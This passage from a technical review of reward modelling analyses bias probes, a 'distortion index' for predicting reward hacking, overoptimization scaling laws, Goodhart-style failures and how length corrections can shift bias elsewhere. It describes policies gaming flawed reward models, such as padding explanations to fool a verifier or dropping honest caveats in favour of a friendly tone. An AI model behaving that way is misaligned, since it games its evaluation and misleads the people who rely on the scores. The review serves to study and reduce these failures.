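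### What two pairs can show

The bias probes in Nadaf's software are an example of an underpowered test. Each probe compares two versions of an answer, such as a hedged and a confident one. The software reports Cohen's d, the average score difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. A positive value means the reward model gives the biased version a higher score on average.

| Attribute | Pairs | Skywork | ArmoRM |
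|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 | −1.13 | −0.02 |
| Confidence | 2 | −2.08 | 2.40 |
| Formatting | 2 | −0.95 | 0.91 |
| Sycophancy | 2 | −5.82 | −11.92 |
| Repetition | 1 | Infinite | Infinite |

The infinite values arise because a single pair has no spread, so the software divides by zero. With two pairs, d depends heavily on how similar the two differences are. If the biased version loses 1.0 and 1.1 points, d is −21. If it loses 1 and 3 points, d is only −2, although the average loss is nearly twice as large. Even if an attribute had no effect, both differences would have the same sign half the time.

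If the software computes the standard deviation as the infinite values suggest, a result from two pairs must exceed 12.7 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. None of the confidence, formatting or sycophancy values does, and the length results are also far from significant. Nadaf warns that the effect sizes are only directional, but still lists the opposite signs for confidence and formatting among the main findings.

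The preprint recommends at least 30 pairs per attribute for reliable claims. By the calculation above, 30 pairs are enough to detect a 75% preference but would usually miss a 60% preference.

### Predictions about larger models

Nadaf also published three predictions about scale without testing them. In larger reward models, the preference should form later in the network, attribution and patching results should differ more because larger models have more redundant paths, and concept vectors should align better with the reward direction. Nadaf proposes testing these predictions on Skywork models built on Gemma 2, with 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters, and then on Nemotron-4-340B-Reward.

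These predictions specify a direction but not an effect size or a result that would refute them. Three models would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six, so the order alone would be weak support. With four models, the chance drops to one in 24. But Nemotron's scoring head has several outputs, so including it would change more than model size. Google also never released an eight-billion-parameter Gemma 2, so the middle model may be Skywork's Llama-based one. Skywork's V2 models built on Qwen3 would make a cleaner series, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

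It would be easy to add an effect size to the prediction about the depth at which the preference forms. In Skywork, the depth at which the preference reached half its final value had a standard deviation across pairs of about 0.13 of the model's depth. With 200 pairs per model, a study could detect a shift of about 0.04, or a little more than one layer in a 32-layer model. The prediction about attribution and patching isn't ready to test, because the published comparison used only one pair per category and a patching method that probably misaligned the two responses.

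### The distortion index

A bolder prediction is that we can use a number calculated before training to predict which quality a policy will sacrifice. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) provides the theory, adapting an economic model of employees who neglect whatever their employer can't measure.

They assume that a response has N qualities, that the evaluation covers only K of them, and that the policy divides a limited amount of effort among all N, with diminishing returns. People give quality i the weight wᵢ, and the evaluation gives it the weight rᵢ. The policy behaves as if its own weight were

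λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a measured quality, and (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unmeasured one.

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation, rather than people's actual aims, drives the policy's behaviour. The distortion index of a quality is the policy's weight on that quality divided by wᵢ. In the example below, λ is 0.5, people value three qualities equally, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it.

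| Quality | wᵢ | rᵢ | Policy's weight | Distortion index | Ideal effort | Policy's effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly tone | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 33% | 78% |
| Accuracy | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 33% | 20% |
| Honest caveats | 1 | Unmeasured | 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% | 2% |

Total quality falls from 1.73 to 1.47. Wang and Huang prove that an unmeasured quality never gets more than its ideal effort and that total quality always falls.

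The example also contradicts their corollary that a measured quality with an index above 1 gets more than its ideal effort. Accuracy has an index of 1.5 but gets less than its ideal effort, because so much effort goes to tone. The theory supports a narrower prediction, that the quality with the lowest index gets less than its ideal effort and the one with the highest gets more.

Comparing the index with 1 is also doubtful because doubling a reward model's scores doubles every rᵢ without changing the ranking of the qualities. The theory also requires every rᵢ to be positive, but real reward models penalize some useful qualities, such as hedging. A policy might neglect those qualities even more than the unmeasured ones.

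To apply the index, Wang and Huang suggest asking experts for wᵢ and estimating rᵢ from gradients or by altering responses, which is close to measuring a bias strength. They left experiments to future work.

### What Nadaf's version measures

Nadaf's software calculates a different quantity under the same name. The user supplies preference pairs as probes and labels each with the qualities it targets. The software rescales the score gaps so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1, and calls the result c. It then computes

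coverage = 1 − product of (1 − c) over the probes for that quality,

distortion = 1 − coverage / highest coverage of any quality.

A high distortion marks a neglected quality here, whereas in the original theory a low one does. Suppose honesty, accuracy and tone have one probe each, with gaps of 0.5, 2 and 3.5 points. The rescaled gaps are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the distortions are 1, 0.5 and 0. The software would flag honesty as neglected, although the reward model favours the honest answer. It would do the same if the gaps were 10, 11 and 12, because the smallest gap always becomes 0. A quality with no probes also gets a distortion of 1, whatever the reward model does.

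Nadaf proposes to test the index by leaving one quality out of the evaluation when training a reward model, calculating the index, then training a policy with PPO and checking whether that quality declines. If the probes also omitted that quality, the index would flag it automatically, so success would not show whether the index can detect a neglected quality.

A fairer test would use the same probes for six qualities throughout. One team would train six reward models, each on data in which a different quality had no effect on the labels. A second team, without knowing which quality that was, would use the index to predict which quality each policy will sacrifice. Guessing would get at least four of the six right less than 1% of the time, so four could be the threshold for success. The second team should also record the quality with the smallest bias strength for each model, because the index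 is only useful if it predicts better than that simpler measure.

### The closest test so far

No one seems to have published a direct test of either version. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) tests a related idea on deliberately flawed verifiers instead of trained reward models. In its task, a language model explains why a security policy allowed or blocked a request. A program calculates exactly which features of the request decided the outcome, so every explanation has a true reward.

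Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each flawed verifier's selection error, the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, and whether its scores were too high or too low on average. One verifier checked only whether the cited features were sufficient for the decision, so it couldn't detect padding with irrelevant ones. Its selection error was 0.21, and its scores were too high on average. They predicted that a policy trained against it would cite more and more features, and it did. In one run, the verifier's score reached 0.94 while the true reward fell from 0.73 to 0.67. They call this result predicted but not pre-registered, because they wrote the prediction down without a timestamp.

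A language model used as a verifier provided a sharper test. It scored the untrained policy's explanations too high, so the researchers informally expected the policy to exploit it. The audit results suggested the opposite, because the verifier's selection error was only 0.09 and its scores were slightly too low on average. After training with the verifier, the policy's true reward was 0.865, about the same as the 0.871 from training on the exact reward.

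The audit was much worse at predicting the size of the damage. In the first experiments, the policy trained with the verifier that missed padding scored 0.218 lower on true reward than the policy trained with the exact reward. In ten replication runs with different software, models and settings, it always scored lower, but by 0.017 to 0.096. The researchers tested several explanations for the smaller gaps, including numerical precision and the number of trainable weights, and none accounted for them.

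## Measuring how true quality falls as a policy is optimized

Optimizing a policy against a reward model eventually lowers its true quality, so a developer has to decide when to stop. This requires measuring true quality at many stages, which involves judging thousands of responses by a better standard than the reward model itself. Because paying people to do this is expensive, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced human judges with a second, larger reward model. Later studies have kept the core of that design.

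### A reward model in place of people

The larger model, called the gold reward model, defines the true reward; Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy generated pairs of responses, and the response with the higher gold score in each pair counted as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized the policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the resulting responses with the gold model.

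The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. Gao and colleagues set the initial policy's average gold score to 0 and the standard deviation of the gold scores to 1, so a gold score of 1 is one standard deviation above that average.

The gold model is usually much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this imitates reality, where human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) repeated the best-of-n experiment with two gold models, and with both, the gap between proxy and gold scores widened as n grew.

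### The KL divergence of best-of-n

To plot gold score against the amount of optimization, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of the latter and chose the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n, they calculated it from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula follows from ranking all possible responses to a prompt by score. If u is the share of the initial policy's responses that score below a given one, then u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the initial policy. For the best of n draws, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over these best responses. Their average log u is −1/n, which gives log n − (n − 1)/n.

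This derivation assumes that the n draws are all different. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general the formula gives only an upper bound on the KL divergence. If a prompt has just two equally likely answers, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, while the formula keeps growing with n. They also proved that the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely response. With n at 100 and no response more likely than one in a million, the error is below 0.02. The formula is therefore reliable for long free-form answers but not for short ones that the policy often repeats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) confirms the bound and derives similar ones for other measures of divergence.

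### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of the KL divergence. They found that two short formulas fitted the gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both curves, α describes the gain from optimization and β describes how quickly that gain erodes. They are fitted separately for each method, so neither can be compared between the two curves.

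For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd. The curve peaks where the slope is zero, at d = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to n of about 1,400.

| n | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
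| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

In this example, 100 draws already achieve 94% of the highest possible gain. The gold score is only slightly higher at its peak, at 1,400 draws, and has fallen only slightly by 60,000. It wouldn't return to zero until d = 5, which would take about 200 billion draws.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold score is α − β − β log d. The slope is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score peaks at β exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36, when d = 2.72 and the KL divergence is 7.4.

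Because of the exponential, a small error in fitting the reinforcement learning curve can put the predicted peak far from the true one. If β were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the peak would move from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20. For best-of-n, the same 20% reduction in β would move the peak only from 6.25 to 9.8.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6, and then tested it by running the experiment up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10. The gold scores followed the extrapolated curve well. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the coefficients at low KL and compared the curve with held-out results at higher KL. This test is weaker because they had already used all the data to choose the formula. They show both comparisons as plots and don't report a numerical measure of the error.

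The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right at the very start of training. A version with log(1 + d) avoids this problem but extrapolated much worse. The proxy scores were also harder to model than the gold scores, and the fits underestimated the proxy scores at high KL.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies led to higher gold scores when the amount of data was held fixed. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. For both methods β fell as the proxy grew, and for reinforcement learning a single value of α fitted every size. A developer could therefore train a few small reward models, fit the trend and estimate the peak for a larger one. The trend has a lower size limit, and Gao and colleagues excluded two even smaller proxies that did little better than guessing.

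More preference data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though α and β changed less regularly with data than with proxy size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely improved on chance. Extra passes over the same data helped much less than new data. After one pass over 2,000 pairs, the loss on held-out pairs was 0.686, close to the 0.693 of a model that scores both responses equally. Four passes lowered it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different pairs lowered it to 0.655.

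Policy size mattered less than expected. The six-billion-parameter policy started with better responses than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The comparison covers only two sizes, so it is weak evidence of a general trend.

KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing the two optimization methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, because some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the gold or proxy score. The methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak gold score.

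Gao and colleagues ran most of the reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but its gold score was no better. The penalty only made training settle at a lower divergence, much as stopping early would have done. They warn that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

Training a new reward model partway through should help more. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances d add up, splitting the optimization into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, raises the final gold score by βd log k. In the example above, two rounds would raise it from 1.36 to 2.30 at the same total distance. This follows from the formula, but the researchers didn't test it.

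### The same pattern without a separate reward model

DPO has no separate proxy to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that quality can still rise and then fall. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They ran each method with seven values of β, which sets the strength of the KL penalty. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset, rather than by a gold score.

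For all three methods, win rates peaked at a moderate KL divergence and fell beyond it. Policies with a weak penalty often did best after a quarter of one pass over the data, then got worse. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs had little or no correlation with the win rate, so it did not reliably show this decline.

The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The results are good evidence that performance peaks and then declines, but not that one of these two formulas is better than the other.

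The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest overoptimized less, and hardly at all with IPO. Under DPO the policy is also the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model too. These results therefore don't necessarily conflict with the earlier work, which found that policy size had a weak effect.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to responses missing from the data. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the dataset contains two labels, one preferring the first response to the second and the other preferring the reverse. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy changes the probabilities of the first two responses by the same factor. A policy that gives each of them 50% satisfies this, but so does one that gives nearly all its probability to the third response, which isn't in the data.

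### How much optimization the data can support

The 2022 experiments varied the amount of preference data without producing a formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September. They imagine a large set of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different responses and gives no information about the rest. A policy can at best pick the best of those it has information about, and the expected maximum of N normal draws grows only like √(2 log N). A limit of K on the KL divergence restricts the gain in a similar way. Together, the two limits give

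gain ≤ σ√(2 min[K, log(1 + 2pM)]),

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The researchers also prove that a suitable dataset and policy can achieve a gain of this order.

If the formula is right, the useful amount of optimization grows with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons would justify raising K by log 10, or about 2.3, which for best-of-n means drawing about ten times as many responses. Because p is unknown, the formula gives the rate of this growth but not the point at which to stop optimizing. Its curve levels off instead of falling like the earlier ones because it describes the most that the data could support, and a badly trained proxy can do worse.

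To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model built on Llama. They trained proxies from Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n.

For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and one in log M explained 99.0%, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The two logarithmic formulas are nearly indistinguishable over this range. With log M, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds as much as going from 3,000 to 30,000, and with √(log M) it adds only 11% less. √(log M) fitted significantly better only for the larger proxies with noise-free labels. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly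 better. The experiment strongly supports slow, roughly logarithmic growth, but the evidence for the square root is much weaker.

The way the dataset grew also limits what the result shows. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the dataset could grow only by adding prompts, and the smallest dataset had two. Training took one step per 600 comparisons, so the proxy trained on the smallest dataset received one update and the proxy trained on the largest received 500. Some of the improvement from enlarging the smallest datasets may therefore come from extra training steps, although repeated passes over the data made no difference in the 2022 experiments.

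The slow growth persisted when the team drew the labels at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed a third of them, and when they reweighted the sampled responses to imitate the optimal KL-regularized policy. But they didn't train any policies or collect any human labels.

### Why a KL penalty may not prevent failure

These curves show how quality changed in particular experiments. They don't show whether limiting the KL divergence protects a policy in general. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, argue that the answer depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

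The proxy reward is the true reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, so extreme values are rare but not vanishingly rare. If the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, a policy can achieve any average score with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, just by producing a few responses with enormous scores.

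Suppose a policy raises the share of its responses that score above t to 1/t and otherwise behaves as before. The average score then rises by 1 to 1.5 points in every row below. The KL divergence this requires depends on how rare such scores were originally.

| Threshold t | New share above t | KL if the original share was 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL if it was e⁻ᵗ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
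| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, the KL penalty shrinks towards zero while the gain in reward remains. In the last row, 9,999 responses in 10,000 are the same as before, so average true quality can hardly have improved. Kwa and colleagues prove that a gain of any size is possible this way, without assuming that the error is independent of the true reward. In such a case, the KL-regularized objective has no maximum.

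The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think a fixed penalty would more likely lead to both a high score and a high KL divergence. They see more danger in setups that hold the divergence at a target value. A reward with an upper limit would prevent this kind of failure.

The researchers also examined two open reward models of the time, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama model looked roughly normally distributed, as did the Pythia model's scores for random strings of tokens. The shape of Starling's score distribution for random strings was unclear. A search for extreme scores found nothing that a policy could exploit without a large KL divergence. A policy that used the best string from the search in 1% of its responses would have had a KL divergence of 13.35, and its average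 score would have risen by only about 0.03 points.

This evidence is reassuring but limited. A sample of 16,000 contains few or no events rarer than one in 16,000, the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. A small amount of newer evidence comes from the 70-billion-parameter gold model used by Aouad and colleagues. On the four prompts they examined, the longer tail of its scores was at the low end, where a policy can't exploit it. But four prompts are too few to be conclusive, and a policy is trained on the proxy's scores rather than the gold model's.

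### Why light tails aren't enough

Light-tailed errors guarantee that optimization keeps improving true quality only under further conditions, chiefly that the errors are independent of the true reward. If both are also normally distributed, a fixed share of every gain in proxy reward is real:

real share = variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of error).

With equal variances, half of every increase is real, and true quality never falls. Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that errors and true quality are related. They give an example in which true quality has a standard normal distribution and the error is zero except for middling responses, those with a quality between −1 and 1. The highest scores then all come from middling responses. However strictly one selects for score, average quality can't rise above 1. (They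 give the limit as 0, but within the middling group, better responses reach a high score more often, which pushes the average towards 1.)

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out what happens when true reward and error are jointly normal and correlated. If a is the variance of the true reward, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, then selecting responses with a proxy reward above a high threshold m gives an average true reward of about

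m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

With c = 0, this reduces to the share above. They assume that a is larger than b, which keeps the result positive. Without that assumption, it can be negative. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the true reward falls by a quarter of a point for every point the proxy reward rises. It falls from the start because the relationship between jointly normal quantities is a straight line, so no such model can produce a curve that first rises and then falls.

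That shape requires the errors to change as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues suggest that if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers so long that extra length no longer helps. They attribute the β term mostly to errors of this kind and interpret its decline in larger proxies as greater robustness.

Heavy tails and dependence together can do more harm than either alone. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed an example of the strong form, where large errors occur mainly on bad responses. Average quality starts at 1 and falls towards 0, its lowest possible value. It falls faster when the error has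 a lighter tail, so measuring the tail alone would be misleading about the danger in this example.

### When the gold model is wrong too

All the gold scores above come from a reward model, which may have the same faults as the proxy. Shared faults are hard to detect in this design because the proxy is trained on the gold model's labels. If the gold model scores padded answers too highly, the proxy will learn to do the same. A policy that learns to pad will then raise both scores, and the experiment will record the padding as an improvement.

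An example published by Gao and colleagues shows such a fault. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the proxy selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. At n = 30,000, it selected a rambling answer about potholes damaging vehicles, which had a gold score of 0.55. Most people would prefer the sponge, but by the gold score alone, the extra optimization seems to have helped. One riddle can't show how common such errors are.

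A shared error can also move the peak. Take the best-of-n example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, and suppose that 0.3d of the gold score comes from a fault that people dislike or ignore. Quality as people would judge it is then d(0.7 − 0.2d), which peaks at d = 1.75, or about 57 draws, compared with 1,400 for the gold score. If a developer stopped at the gold peak, judged quality would have fallen from 0.61 to 0.50.

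The measured decline in quality can also be larger than the true decline. An optimized policy writes text unlike anything in the gold model's training data, so the gold model may give low scores to acceptable but unfamiliar responses.

Gold and proxy reward models are likely to share errors. In the 2022 experiments, the gold model, the proxies and the policy all belonged to the GPT-3 family. The ensemble results of Eisenstein and colleagues, described earlier, also suggest that models with the same pretraining make similar mistakes. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer to real training. Using a Llama gold model with Qwen3 proxies, as Aouad and colleagues did, removes one source of correlation, but not the biases that the proxies learn from the gold labels.

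We can look for those biases by testing which simple features the gold model rewards. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) builds a reward from visible features, including length, repetition and relevance to the question, and checks whether the gold score rises with this reward during training. The counterfactual pairs described earlier could serve the same purpose with less work, since they don't require training a policy.

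People can check the gold score directly by comparing responses from a few points on the curve. If the gold score has fallen since its peak, people should prefer responses from the peak to those from the later point in a blind comparison. The sample sizes calculated earlier show how many pairs this needs. Comparing the peak with a much earlier point would show whether people's preferences peaked before the gold score did.

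Even that check measures agreement with the labellers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that labels collected in a controlled setting are a proxy for what users want, and that a nearly perfect reward model is at best correlated with performance in use. The synthetic curves are therefore more useful for comparing reward models under the same gold standard than for choosing the KL divergence at which to stop a real training run.

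## Checking a bias correction on the policy it produces

Stopping training early limits the damage from a flawed reward model, but many developers would rather correct the flaw. They usually check the correction on an audit distribution, a fixed set of prompts and responses, to confirm that the scores no longer depend on length, for example, and that accuracy has held up. But a policy trained on the corrected scores writes its own responses (the policy-induced distribution), and these can be worse than before. Lamparth and colleagues describe one way this happens, which they call reward bias substitution. The correction weakens one bias, and training then pushes the policy further towards another.

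### How removing one bias can strengthen another

Suppose a reward model adds one point for each standard deviation of length, of confidence and of accuracy. Only accuracy matters to users, so length and confidence are biases. In the reference policy, longer answers tend to hedge more, so length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5. Longer answers are also slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.2), while confidence and accuracy are unrelated. If all three are normally distributed, KL-regularized training shifts the average of each feature by

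shift = sum over all features of (correlation with that feature × its weight in the score) / β.

When β is 1, the original scores raise confidence by −0.5 + 1 + 0 = 0.5 standard deviations. A developer now removes the length bonus.

| | Length | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the original score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight in the corrected score | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Policy's shift, original score | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
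| Policy's shift, corrected score | −0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The length bonus had been holding confidence down because it favoured longer answers, which contain more hedging. Removing the bonus doubles the rise in confidence, although the weight on confidence hasn't changed. Accuracy falls because writing at length had slightly improved it.

Suppose the audit responses come from many different models, and the three features are uncorrelated among them. On these responses, the corrected scores don't vary with length and depend on confidence exactly as before. The share of pairs in which the more accurate response scores higher rises from 70% to 75%. Although none of these results is bad, the trained policy is more confident and less accurate.

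### A length penalty in real training

Lamparth and colleagues tested for this effect by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), one of the group-based algorithms described earlier, with four answers per prompt. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from each score per 100 tokens of the answer. They trained four seeds for 600 steps at each penalty strength.

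They then tested the 12 policies on new prompts. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, each policy gave an answer and the probability that the answer was right. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test, to check general ability. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
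| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% (59–62) | 61% (59–63) | 62% (60–63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% (71–74) | 71% (67–74) | 65% (62–69) |
| Right answers dropped when the user objects | 65% | 58% (52–64) | 65% (59–70) | 60% (54–66) |

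The strongest penalty shortened answers by 34 tokens, and TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 percentage points while MMLU accuracy held steady. Training without a penalty did not change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the drop. The weaker penalty's effects on both were within the margin of error.

Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure moved from length to confidence, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence of harm. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points without the penalty to 43 points with the strongest one, but about four fifths of that growth came from the fall in accuracy. They didn't test whether the reward model favoured the more confident answers that the policies wrote. They also didn't count refusals, which would lower TriviaQA accuracy without any change in what the policy knows. The wide interval for accuracy (29% to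 52%) suggests that the four seeds gave very different results.

The penalty may also have been much larger than the bias. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended prompts, this reward model's scores correlated at only 0.13 with length among responses to the same prompt. Training without the penalty lengthened answers by just 12 tokens, although its 256-token limit left little room for growth. The researchers chose the penalties in advance rather than estimating them from the scores, so 8 points per 100 tokens may have turned a slight preference for long answers into a strong one for short answers. A control run could add an equally strong reward for something irrelevant, such as a particular closing word. If TriviaQA accuracy fell there too, the cause would be the size of the added term, not its effect on length.

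### Five outcomes and two theorems

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing the policy trained on the original scores with the one trained on the corrected scores. They check whether true quality rose or fell, and whether the average of any other unwanted feature changed.

- Success means that quality rose and no other unwanted feature changed.
- Contaminated success means that quality rose, but another unwanted feature changed too.
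- Substitution means that another unwanted feature changed and quality fell or stayed the same.
- Overcorrection means that quality fell and no other unwanted feature changed.
- No effect means that neither changed.

A correction counts as contaminated if it changes any other unwanted feature, even for the better. A length correction that also made a policy less overconfident would get this label, which is hard to justify. A developer should report the direction of each change along with the label.

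The first theorem is that no score calculated from audit data can reliably distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the true quality of every audit response is known. The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the audit data fixed, and changes only the reference policy. In the example above, this change alone can produce each of the outcomes.

| Outcome | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy |
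|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Contaminated success | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Substitution | −0.5 | 0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The audit results are identical in all five rows because the audit contains no information about how the features correlate in the reference policy's answers. Adding more audit responses of the same kind, or more features, doesn't help. The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between length and the second bias, so the second bias shrinks in that case.

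According to the second theorem, a developer can determine the outcome from the responses of the two trained policies, given their true quality and a list of the unwanted features. This follows almost directly from the definitions, which refer only to this information. The hard part in practice is getting a trustworthy measure of quality and a complete list. If a developer tracks three features, the test can establish at most that none of those three got worse.

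### How realistic are the assumptions?

The first theorem requires the audit responses to differ from what the reference policy writes, as they usually do in benchmarks such as RewardBench 2. If the audit responses do come from the reference policy, a researcher who knows β can weight each one by exp(score/β) and estimate the trained policy's averages without training it. This is practical only for mild optimization. In the example, the original scores produce a KL divergence of 1.2, and 1,000 weighted responses are about as informative as 90 ordinary ones. At a KL divergence of 10, it would take about 500 million weighted responses to match one ordinary response.

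The theorem also shows only that such cases exist, and they may be rare. Audit scores have some predictive value. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models trained on labels with different amounts of noise. The rank correlation between a model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Audits are therefore useful for rejecting bad reward models, but they can't show that a correction worked.

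Both theorems describe the exact optimum of KL-regularized training, which real runs don't reach. This hardly matters for the second theorem, because researchers can measure the averages on whatever policies their training produced. Another assumption is that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. That is roughly true of length and confidence, but not of length and bullet points, since a five-word answer can't contain 20 bullet points.

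The most doubtful assumption is that features divide neatly into unwanted and relevant ones. A feature counts as unwanted if it has no relation to true quality among responses to the same prompt that match on every other tracked feature. Length often fails this test because longer answers can be more complete. Confidence may fail it too. In the TriviaQA results without a penalty, a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one 72% of the time. Those comparisons are between different questions, so they aren't conclusive, but they make it doubtful that confidence is irrelevant. The correction failed either way, but if confidence counts as relevant, the failure was overcorrection instead of substitution.

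There is better evidence that unwanted features are correlated in real responses. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for model and post. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy as well as confidence. In their training runs, however, there was no clear trend in the share of right answers that policies abandoned under pressure. That is a different kind of sycophancy, and the intervals are wide enough to allow a rise of about 10 percentage points.

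The outcome can also depend on which audit responses are used to estimate the correction. In a simulation where the reward for length followed a curve, the researchers estimated the correction on two audit sets. With the first, the estimated effect of length was positive, the correction removed it, and the policy's quality fell by 0.10. The second set had much shorter answers, and the estimated effect was negative, so the correction increased the reward for length. Quality rose by 0.14 because longer answers were better in this simulation.

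### What published corrections report

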